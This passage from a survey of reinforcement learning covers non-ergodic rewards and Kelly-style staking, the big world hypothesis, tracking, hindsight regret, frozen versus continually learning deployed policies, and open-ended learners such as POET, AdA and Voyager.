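Baumann and colleagues trained PPO, the algorithm described earlier for language models, to choose how much to stake, using the change in wealth each round as the reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median player started with 100 and ended with 0.00025, while the mean final wealth was 115. Staking everything would have left the median player with far less. A constant stake of about 70 percent would give roughly the median they observed.

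Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,010. Even that many runs would badly underestimate the expected amount, which would be more than a thousand trillion at a constant 70 percent stake. Nearly all of that amount comes from winning streaks too rare to turn up in a million runs. In blackjack, 500,000 games were enough for very good estimates because no single game could dominate the average.

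The researchers then set the reward to the change in the logarithm of wealth. A 50 percent gain adds the same amount to the logarithm whether the player has 10 or 10,000, and the expected change is largest when the player stakes a quarter of their wealth. The median after 1,000 rounds was now 5,645 and the mean 15,883. Staking a quarter every round would give a median of about 50,000, so PPO hadn't found the best stake exactly. In some training runs it settled on staking nothing, which keeps the original 100.

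Some existing methods do not solve this problem. Average-reward reinforcement learning maximises the reward per step over an endless run, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it also favours staking everything, because it takes the expected value before letting time go to infinity. They also tried an exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive learning, but its risk-averse version always staked nothing.

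Another option is to maximise a risk measure, such as the average of the worst few percent of returns. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) shows that the usual measures don't suit an agent whose run never ends. If the agent assesses its return at a fixed time, later events can't affect the assessment, and if it waits for the whole run, it needs unlimited memory.

### A delivery robot and two kinds of reward ergodicity

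Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, which earns 80 points a trip, or a risky route, which earns 90 but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot before it delivers. The risky route averages about 89 points a trip. If the owner trains the policy one trip at a time and replaces the robot after each loss, the risky route looks better. But a single robot on that route completes an average of 99 trips before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

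Unlike the problem in the coin game, this one goes away if the agent looks far enough ahead. The safe route has the higher expected total for any robot due to make 23 trips or more, or, with discounting, once γ is above about 0.92. The one-trip training went wrong because the resets hid the consequences of losing a robot.

The two averages can agree in a strong or a weaker sense. Strong reward ergodicity means that at every step t, with probability 1,

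expected reward at step t = average reward per step over one endless run

Asymptotic reward ergodicity requires only that the left side approach the right side as t grows. Suppose a robot always starts in a garage, where it earns nothing, and later earns a steady income. It can't satisfy the strong version, but it can satisfy the asymptotic one.

For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, asymptotic ergodicity follows if the agent can get from every state to every other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle. The share of time it spends in each state then converges to the same value in every run. The risky robot breaks this condition because it can't return from destruction, although its two averages eventually agree, at zero. The coin game breaks it because wealth can take infinitely many values.

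Rewards can be ergodic even when the MDP is not. An agent that never leaves its starting state and always receives a reward of 1 has ergodic rewards, although it never reaches any other state. Baumann and colleagues also offer an example of the reverse, an ergodic MDP with non-ergodic rewards, in which an agent moves at random between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1. The example fails under their own definition. The total reward can grow arbitrarily far from zero, but the total divided by the number of steps still goes to zero, which is the expected reward.

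### Three remedies

The logarithm suits the coin game because gains and losses are proportional to wealth. Baumann and colleagues also have a method for when the designer doesn't know how rewards behave. It records a run and estimates v(x), the average squared size of the next change when the return so far is x. It then builds a new scale h on which changes are about equally large everywhere, by giving h the slope

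h′(x) = 1/√v(x)

In the coin game, the typical change is proportional to x, so the slope of h is proportional to 1/x, which makes h a logarithm. PPO trained on a scale learned this way reached a median of 17,517.

They then added the method to a basic policy-gradient algorithm and tested it on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. The modified algorithm did slightly better than the basic one at balancing a pole on a cart when the pole was twice as long. On a jointed arm with a longer link, the basic algorithm ended up near the minimum reward, while the modified one still worked. But each comparison covers only five runs. The method also needs a complete run before it can learn, and its scale doesn't depend on the agent's state.

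Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective and mix in an estimate of growth:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × growth rate

To estimate growth, their program adds up the rewards over N steps and takes the Nth root, keeping the sign. This method beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every nonzero λ they tried in a simulated moon landing, and for most in pole balancing. But in the moon landing N was only 2, so the "growth rate" was the square root of the sum of two rewards. Taking the root shrinks large rewards relative to small ones, which might help for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. The mean score rose along with the median, so neither task required sacrificing the average to improve the typical run.

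A third method keeps the reward unchanged and repeats the gamble within each training episode. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) first gave a DQN a choice between a certain 20 percent gain and a bet that either doubles wealth or halves it. The bet gives higher expected wealth until the chance of halving reaches 53 percent, but higher long-run growth only up to 37 percent. Agents trained on single rounds switched to the safe option near 53 percent, while agents trained on repeated rounds switched near 37 percent.

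In another experiment, the bet either tripled the stake or cut it to a fifth, with equal probability. The Kelly stake for this bet is 37.5 percent of wealth, while staking everything maximizes expected wealth. The agent chose one fraction to stake, the program applied it for up to 20 rounds, and the reward was the total change in wealth. With a single round, agents learned to stake nearly everything or nearly nothing. With more rounds, they learned to stake close to the Kelly fraction.

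This may seem odd, because staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth after 20 rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that when the gamble is repeated, typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience. If it stakes everything at even odds, nearly two-thirds of the expected amount comes from runs with at least 19 wins in 20. Such runs turn up about twice in 100,000 episodes, the full length of training. The remedy therefore seems to depend on the agent rarely seeing the largest wins, and a much longer training run might undo it.

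### Whether a logarithmic reward is enough

A designer could say that this needs no new theory. If the state includes current wealth and the reward is the change in log wealth, an ordinary algorithm that maximises expected return will stake a quarter of its wealth. Every toss then offers the same choice of fractions, with the same probable effects on the reward, just as every pull of a slot machine does. A thousand tosses in one run are therefore as informative as a thousand separate runs. The smaller stake comes from the logarithm, since an agent that knows its wealth but is rewarded in plain money still stakes everything.

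The usual reply is that wealth never settles into a repeating distribution. With a quarter stake, about two-thirds of players have between 1,500 and 1.7 million after 1,000 rounds, and the range keeps widening. As with the running clock, a lookup table would rarely use the same row twice, and a neural network would eventually receive amounts far outside its training data.

This does no harm in the plain coin game, because the best fraction to stake is the same at every level of wealth, so the agent can ignore how much it has. But if the casino sets a maximum stake of 1,000, a player with 2,000 can still stake a quarter of their money, while a player with a million can't. Wealth then affects what the agent can do and how fast its money grows. The objection is right about the coin game, but the simple solution relies on the designer knowing that the same proportions recur even though the amounts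 of money don't.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters and his collaborators apply the same reasoning to human decisions in a programme called ergodicity economics. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, propose judging a gamble by how wealth grows over time, without a utility function, the economist's measure of what an amount of money is worth to a person. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory applies to one-off choices and requires no assumption about averages over time. They describe a choice between two processes that run for three rounds. In each round, the first takes away 99.9 percent of wealth with certainty, and the second multiplies wealth by ten, apart from a 1 in 10,000 chance of an astronomically large loss. The first has the better long-run growth rate,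 but almost anyone would choose the second for three rounds.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the programme makes too few testable predictions. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard it as traditional growth optimisation with a new "metaphysical justification". Peters and Adamou reply with a testable prediction, that people's attitudes to risk should change with how their wealth grows. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that people were more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to or subtracted from it, and that their caution was close to the level that maximises growth. Doctor and colleagues object that the multiplying gambles were also harder to work out, which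 could itself make people cautious.

Neither side disputes the arithmetic of the coin game, and a designer of learning agents can use it without settling what people should want. If a single agent must live on its own winnings, its money grows fastest in the long run when it stakes a quarter of that money each round. A company that runs ten thousand agents on separate coins and pools their money after every round can let each agent stake nearly everything.

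## Agents smaller than their world: learning that never finishes

A learner could play the coin game well without keeping track of its wealth, but few environments can be simplified this way. In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis: in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't store the best action for every state, so it needs approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world may work badly in the next, so the agent has to change it.

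Javed and Sutton contrast this with the view that an agent with capacity to spare can find a lasting solution, after which it has nothing left to learn. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets their hypothesis against the related Platonic representation hypothesis, under which neural networks should converge on similar, simple explanations of the data as they get bigger. If that is right, an agent could train in a learned simulator and then work in the real world without further training.

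Bigger computers alone don't guarantee better learning. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with a limited number of memory states and lets both the memory and the world grow. If the number of possible situations grows as the square root of the memory, going from a thousand memory states to a million raises the memory per situation from about 32 to 1,000, and learning approaches the ideal. If the number of situations grows as the memory to the power 1.5, the same increase cuts the memory per situation from about 0.03 to 0.001, and performance eventually gets worse despite the added memory.

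Many of the researchers who start from the big world hypothesis work at the University of Alberta. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, sets out their aim of building long-lived agents that interact with "a vastly more complex world".

### A fixed world that seems to change

An agent that is too small for its world may have to keep learning even if the world never changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, demonstrated this with a simple prediction problem, and Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives detailed results. The world is a ring of twenty positions, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones in a row. At each step, the agent either wanders to a neighbouring position at random or looks at the colour of its current one. It can't tell where it is, and it stores a single number, w,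 from which it computes the probability that its next look will show black:

y = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

After each look it makes one change, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white:

new w = old w + α × (s − y)

If the step size α shrinks over time, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires, w settles near 0 and the agent gives black a probability of one half forever. No constant prediction does better, because half the ring is black. Koop measures loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour it saw, which is 0.69 per look for a constant prediction of one half.

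An agent that keeps α at 4 does much better. Starting from w = 0, one look at black raises w to 2 and the prediction to 0.88, and a second look raises the prediction to 0.92. When the agent enters the white half, its first look has a loss of about 2.6 but also cuts the prediction to 0.23. With the best step size Koop tried, the average loss was 0.10 for an agent that looked on 80 percent of steps, 0.24 for one that looked on 50 percent, and 0.45 for one that looked on 20 percent. Very large step sizes did worse than the constant prediction, because the agent's predictions became overconfident and were slow to change.

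Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging. The ring doesn't change, but the agent treats all twenty positions as a single state, so the chance of seeing black in that state appears to keep rising and falling. This is aliasing, as in the two rooms with buttons. Tracking helps here because the agent stays in one colour for many steps, so recent observations predict the next colour better than older ones. If the agent saw a random colour at each step, tracking would make its predictions worse.

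This agent arguably needs memory more than it needs learning. When it looks on 80 percent of steps, the colour changes between looks only about 2 percent of the time. A fixed rule that gives the last colour seen a probability of 98 percent would have an average loss of about 0.10, matching the best tracking agent. That rule never changes, although its designer has to know that the last colour is worth remembering and how often the colour changes. Whether the tracking agent is "still learning" therefore depends partly on whether w counts as something it has learned or as a memory of where it has just been.

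### Learning one game of Go at a time

The second example is Go on a 5 by 5 board. Two programs estimated the chance of winning from a weighted sum of local patterns of stones. One learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The other began each game with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 games against itself from the current position. In total, it trained on no more games than the first program, and usually on fewer. Koop reports that this second program won 62.5 percent of 200 games when both programs used only the simplest patterns, and 86.5 percent when they also used patterns of up to 3 by 3.

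A stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the program with fixed weights tends to play there. In one position that Koop describes, playing in the centre loses and playing in a corner wins. The tracking program finds the corner move because its weights only have to be right for the current game.

But the tracking program also has an advantage that few agents have outside games. It has the rules of the game, so it can return to the current position 10,000 times before choosing a move. It doesn't need earlier games to resemble this one, because it gets all the repetition it needs from the current position.

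Lasting knowledge was still useful. Silver built a program with lasting weights, learned over many games, and temporary weights, learned during the current game. Against a weak setting of the program GnuGo, it won 5 percent of games with the lasting weights alone, 18 percent with the temporary weights alone, and 32 percent with both.

### Counting the agent's states instead of the world's

The regret bounds for a finite MDP grow with the number of environment states, so they guarantee nothing in a big world. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves a bound that depends instead on the number of agent states. An agent state is a summary of the past that the agent updates by a fixed rule after each action and observation. The environment can be arbitrarily complex, and its response may depend on the entire history.

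Their example is a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50. Slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Slow service also hurts the station's reputation, so the rate at which new customers arrive depends on the longest of the last twelve service times. The agent's state is a single bit recording whether a customer is present.

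Always choosing fast service earns the most, an average of $0.50 a step. Dong and colleagues also simulated two simpler agents that start with slow service and switch only if the data favour it. Neither switched. One estimated the arrival rate and assumed it would stay the same. The other occasionally tried fast service, but this hardly affected a reputation that depends on the worst of twelve visits. A version of Q-learning with only the one-bit state eventually learned that its choices affect how many customers come.

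Let S be the number of agent states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. If the agent state retains everything that matters for the value of each action, the regret grows no faster than

(√(S × A) + τ) × T^(4/5) + S × A × T^(1/5) + τ⁵

apart from constants and logarithms. The averaging time τ measures how long it takes to judge a policy. From any history, the policy's expected average reward over the next n steps must lie within τ/n of its long-run average. With τ at 50, for instance, a thousand steps are enough to get within 0.05. The τ in the bound belongs to the best policy that uses only the agent state, so it doesn't matter if the truly optimal policy would take forever to judge.

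With 100 agent states, ten actions and an averaging time of 50, the bound on the loss per step falls below 0.1 after about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is too many steps to be practical, but the number is the same whether the environment has a thousand states or infinitely many.

When the agent state leaves out something that matters, the bound also depends on what Dong and colleagues call distortion. This is the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that lead to the same agent state. In the long run, the agent loses at most four times the distortion per step, so the bound is useful only when the distortion is small. Merging the two rooms with buttons gives a distortion of at least 1, so the bound allows a loss of 4 per step even though no step can earn more than 1.

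The theorem also does not cover traps. In Heaven or Hell, every policy's long-run average depends on the first action, so every policy has an infinite averaging time.

The environment's states therefore never have to recur, but the agent's own states do, and someone has to choose them well. Dong and colleagues regard the fixed update rule as a limitation. Some newer programs learn how to summarise the past, but the bound doesn't cover them.

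### An agent inside its environment

Theorists usually treat the agent and its environment as separate, so they can always imagine a bigger agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a real agent is part of the world it has to model. A complete model would have to include the whole agent, which can't fit in its own memory.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define a big world without choosing an arbitrary limit on the agent. Its environments can run any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite pattern of cells inside such a grid and receives observations through the cells at its edge. However large the pattern is, it can't produce every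 sequence of behaviour.

They then define an objective for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If the agent's next stretch of behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but 200 bits given its past, the score is 800. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because knowing the past flips doesn't shorten the description of the later ones.

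No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future observations and actions. They measure interactivity over a planned stretch of behaviour by adding up the squared errors of a frozen copy of the predictor and subtracting those of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 50 and the learning copy's to 10, interactivity is 40. The agent adjusts its policy to increase this number, so it looks for experience that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

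Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, because once learning stops, the two copies of the predictor are identical and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, has to learn forever.

In their experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so its policy has to generate the whole sequence its predictor learns from. They compared two kinds of deep network for the policy. One used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. The other was a deep linear network, which omits that step, so its layers together amount to a single weighted sum, apart from a final rescaling of the output.

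The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions followed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could predict for a short time and one that kept learning could predict throughout. Adding layers raised the network's score a lot, while widening them raised it slightly. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the ReLU network lost its ability to learn, but they did not test this explanation. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may also have favoured the linear policy. The result is also weak evidence about which network would do better in a real environment, because the experiment had no outside environment.

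### Networks that stop being able to learn

Researchers have observed the suspected problem elsewhere and call it loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard deep networks gradually lose plasticity when training continues indefinitely, until they learn no better than a shallow network. This happened both in reinforcement learning and in classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm.

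A ReLU unit can cause the problem if its weighted sum becomes negative for every input. The unit then always outputs zero, and a small change in its weights doesn't change that, so training stops updating them. If this happens to many units, the network has fewer left to learn with. A linear network has no ReLU units, but it can represent only weighted sums of its inputs.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, so the network always has some fresh units like those it started with.

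Loss of plasticity is a problem for building tracking agents. In the ring of twenty positions, an agent could track indefinitely by keeping the step size α large, because it had only one weight to adjust. But a deep network may get worse at tracking the longer it runs, even if the designer never lowers the step size.

### Worlds that an agent enters only once

The usual ways of judging a learner also assume that it can revisit earlier states. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, say that real settings don't allow this: "You, the reader, can never revisit the state before you read these words." If the agent gets only one return from each state, nobody can estimate that state's expected return by averaging.

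They object to four habits that support one another: describing environments as MDPs, aiming for an optimal policy, scoring agents by expected total reward, and testing them in episodes. For example, an MDP guarantees that an optimal policy exists, and episodes make it easy to measure how close a learner has come to it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise the aim of finding an optimal policy and argue for treating learning as adaptation instead of as a search for a solution.

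Bowling and Elelimy replace the MDP with a history process, which gives the probabilities of the next observation based on the entire history of actions and observations and the next action. The process doesn't require any two histories to lead to similar results. After each step, the agent in effect enters a new world that begins from the history so far, and it never returns to an earlier one.

The agent does reuse its own states and policies. Much like the agent at the service station, it sorts histories into a finite number of states, and its policies choose actions in those states. At each step, a learning rule picks one of these policies.

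A deviation is a systematic change to what the learning rule picks. The simplest kind ignores the learning rule and always uses one particular policy. The agent's hindsight regret for a deviation φ over T steps is

(1/T) × the sum, over steps t = 1 to T, of [ Gₜ(φ) − Gₜ ]

Gₜ is the expected discounted return over the next H steps if the agent carries on as usual from its actual history at step t. Gₜ(φ) is that return if the agent instead applies the deviation φ from that point on. An agent is hindsight rational if, in any environment, this regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

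Suppose a street vendor sells either ice cream or soup each day. Ice cream earns 1 on a warm day and nothing on a cold one, and soup does the reverse. For simplicity, only the same day's income counts. Of 100 days, 60 are warm. A vendor who always sells soup earns 40, while always selling ice cream would have earned 60, so the vendor's regret relative to always selling ice cream is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2 per day. A vendor who guesses from yesterday's weather and is right on 85 days has a regret of −0.25 relative to always selling ice cream and −0.45 relative to always selling soup.

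A third vendor, who always sells ice cream, also has no regret after these 100 days. But if the next 100 days are all cold, that vendor will have earned a total of 60, while always selling soup would have earned 140, so the regret rises to 0.4. A vendor who doesn't keep learning can't count on avoiding regret in every possible climate.

No day has to repeat for this to work, but the agent faces the choice between the same two policies every day. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that learning seems to need some structure or repetition in the environment. They get around this by making the guarantee relative. If no single policy would have done well over the agent's life, hindsight rationality with respect to these deviations doesn't require the agent to do well either.

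### Estimating what would have happened

The agent never sees what would have happened under a deviation. Bowling and Elelimy answer that it can estimate this if its choices are random enough. Suppose the vendor sells soup with probability 0.2. To estimate the income from always selling soup, the vendor multiplies each soup day's income by five (1/0.2), counts all other days as zero, and averages over all the days.

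This works well for single days. If the return depends on ten days in a row, the vendor has to wait for a run of ten soup days, which occurs about once in ten million tries, and multiply its return by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The variance of the estimate does have a limit, as Bowling and Elelimy say, but the limit grows very quickly with the horizon.

A deviation would also have changed which worlds the agent entered, but hindsight regret ignores this and applies the deviation only from histories that occurred. At the service station, an agent that always gives slow service starts every comparison with a bad reputation. If H covers enough customers for the reputation to recover, the agent has large regret for not always giving fast service. If H covers only a few, the comparison may miss most of the benefit.

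In Heaven or Hell, no choice of H helps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes to hell has a regret of about 10 for its first decision. Its regret for every later decision is zero, because its actions in hell make no difference. Its average regret is about 0.01 after a thousand steps and keeps falling, so the agent is hindsight rational. Plaut and colleagues' objection to judging an agent only from the state it has reached applies here too.

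Bowling and Elelimy chose this measure over policy regret. Policy regret includes a deviation's effect on later worlds, but it would require the agent to know about worlds it never entered. They say their measure has a clear meaning, which is how much the agent would prefer to have applied the deviation in the situations it actually faced.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that hindsight regret can't rank agents. The agent in heaven and the agent in hell both end up with no regret, but a company choosing between two robots would still want to know which earns more. They accept that leaderboards may have to keep using expected return. Their measure is better suited to checking whether an agent adapts to its circumstances, although they don't offer an algorithm that achieves this.

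### Whether to freeze an agent before using it

Most developers train a policy and then freeze it for use. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues against freezing the policy when the agent is too limited to find the best one and still receives a reliable reward signal after its release.

They give four reasons why such an agent's situation keeps changing. Its own actions alter the world, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The world also changes by itself, through seasons or wear. The agent's owners may come to want something different. And the agent meets situations that its training didn't include.

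To illustrate wear, they simulate a pendulum with a joint that slowly rusts. One agent learns throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers save a frozen copy of its policy and test how the copy does from then on. The later copies do as well as the agent that is still learning when the pendulum is ordinary, but they get worse when it rusts because they never learned to push hard enough. The researchers didn't include an agent retrained at intervals, so the experiment doesn't show how much regular retraining would have helped. The learner also used a linear function of fixed features, so it avoided the problems that deep networks have with endless training.

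Two commercial systems provide more practical evidence. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions they accept. Its developers collect new data for an hour and a half to two hours between updates. They report 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft credits it with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

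These figures show that continual learning can work at a large scale, but not how much of the gain comes from learning continually, because a system trained once on the same kind of feedback might have captured much of it.

Frozen policies have a long record of success. TD-Gammon did not learn during its matches against leading players, and neither did AlphaGo when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Other frozen policies have steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Behdin and colleagues reply that these environments were stable or easy to simulate, or that the agent ran only briefly. They also accept that a perfect checkers program has nothing more to learn, since mathematicians and programmers solved the game in 2007.

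That reply explains the successes, but it also implies that a developer with a stable environment and a good simulator can train the policy first and then freeze it, or retrain it occasionally if the environment drifts slowly. Behdin and colleagues grant that retraining is a way of learning continually. Their main objection is that people have to decide when to do it. Cursor's own system releases a series of updated models, so the practical difference may largely be how often the updates come.

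A frozen network can also adapt by remembering. The language model that won NetHack kept notes in files, and a fixed rule that remembers one colour predicts well in the ring of twenty positions. Behdin and colleagues accept that a model may learn from the text in its context, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for exploring and for working out which actions led to a reward. Their definition of continual learning depends on which parts of the agent count as its policy and which as its learning rule, so an agent that counts as a continual learner can count as fixed if those parts are divided differently.

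Freezing a policy makes it easier to test. Lyft's engineers wrote that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust, and they alternated between the old and new systems to compare them before the full release. Behdin and colleagues respond that a frozen policy can become unsafe as the world changes, and recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. A frozen policy can also give an opponent time to find its weaknesses; attackers found KataGo's by training against a fixed copy of it. But an agent that keeps learning can learn bad behavior from a faulty sensor or a misleading reward, and a developer may have little time to notice before the next update.

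Code completion suits continual learning unusually well. A coding pattern that occurs in one in 10,000 requests comes up about 3,300 times in two hours, whereas a single household robot might go months before the same kind of accident happens twice. A programmer can also ignore a bad suggestion.

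## Open-ended learning: new situations that known features do not cover

An open-ended learner keeps producing or meeting situations that are new to it and that it can still learn from. Scientists are the usual example. A chemist who has worked out how to make a compound doesn't need to work it out again, and the compound may lead to questions that nobody could have asked before. By contrast, a system such as Cursor Tab never stops learning, but its work stays much the same from day to day.

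Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the standpoint of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next, such as its inventions or its trained policies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

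novelty: for any t and any later T, some T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: for any T, if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose an observer has seen 10 products, and its prediction error is 3 for the 20th and 5 for the 50th. Novelty means that some later product is always even harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more products lowers the error, so after 40 products the error for the 50th might fall to 2. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because the observer soon learns all it can about the noise. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels lacks learnability, because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

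Once an agent can do a task every time, further practice teaches it little, and with GRPO it teaches nothing. To keep improving, the agent has to move on to tasks it has rarely or never tried, so as it progresses it loses the repetition it learned from. The new tasks must still share something with earlier ones, or the agent would have to learn each one from scratch.

### A program that invents its own obstacle courses

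*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training networks to cross them. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network, then repeats three steps.

First, POET makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, such as by widening gaps or raising stumps. It changes only courses on which the walker scores at least 200. A score of 230 counts as a solution, and a fall subtracts 100 points. Each new course gets a copy of the old course's walker. POET keeps the course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel ones. At most 20 courses are active at once, and POET removes the oldest to make room.

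Second, POET trains each walker on its own course. It runs the course once with each of 512 small random changes to the network's weights, then shifts the weights towards the changes that scored well. Third, it regularly tests each walker on the other courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

POET's courses are new, but each walker still trains on many exact repeats of them. POET stores the random seed for every course, so it can rebuild the course exactly. The hardest class of courses took an average of 2,178 rounds of training to solve, or about 1.1 million runs of each course.

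That repetition alone wasn't enough. Wang, Lehman and colleagues took courses that POET had solved and trained new networks directly on them for up to 16,000 rounds, or about 8 million runs. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

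The researchers also trained walkers on a series of courses that became steadily harder until they matched a target course, using as many training rounds as POET had. This often worked for the easiest class of targets but failed for the two harder classes.

POET's advantage came largely from moving skills between courses. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up, and POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 rounds, the upright gait scored 349 there and the crouch scored 309. Without these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

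The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers picked the targets from courses POET had already solved. They accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. Its courses differ only in the few kinds of obstacle the designers provided, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), on a later version, acknowledges that the original test world was limited and that there was no general measure of open-ended progress.

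### An agent with billions of possible tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used a much richer set of tasks. Their agent, AdA, moves around a simulated 3D world called XLand 2.0, where the rules change from task to task. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent doesn't always see the rules, so it may have to find them by experiment.

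During training, AdA attempts a task up to six times in a row. The training program resets the world after each attempt but not AdA's memory, so AdA can use what it learned in one attempt in the next. During testing, its network's weights no longer change, so it adapts to a new task entirely through this memory. Like POET, the training program favours tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities.

AdA trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Its training lasted 100 billion steps, and each attempt takes at least 75 steps, so it can have practised at most about 5 percent of the pool. On 1,000 tasks outside the training set, further attempts raised its score in over 80 percent of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

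The test tasks had worlds and rules that were new to AdA, but they mostly required familiar skills. One of the few tasks that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA stopped producing many surprises after about a month of training because of limits in both the tasks and the size of the network.

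### A library of reusable skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores its skills as programs. Minecraft has no set goal, and players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools in a landscape generated by software. Voyager relies on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and doesn't change the model's weights.

In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and belongings, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. It then writes a program to carry out the task. Voyager runs the program and passes back any errors and reports from the game, such as that making sticks requires two more planks, so that GPT-4 can revise it. GPT-4 also judges, under a separate prompt, whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program in a library under a description of what it does. If the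 task is still incomplete after four rounds, Voyager moves on to another. For each new task, Voyager looks up the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can build on them.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Wang, Xie and colleagues then emptied its inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets. AutoGPT is another agent that uses GPT-4, but it has no library of its own.

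| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | – (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

The landscape was new, but the materials and recipes were the same, so a stored program for making a stone shovel would still work. The library cut the number of rounds by about a third. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so much of its ability came from GPT-4 and from the chance to revise each program. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items.

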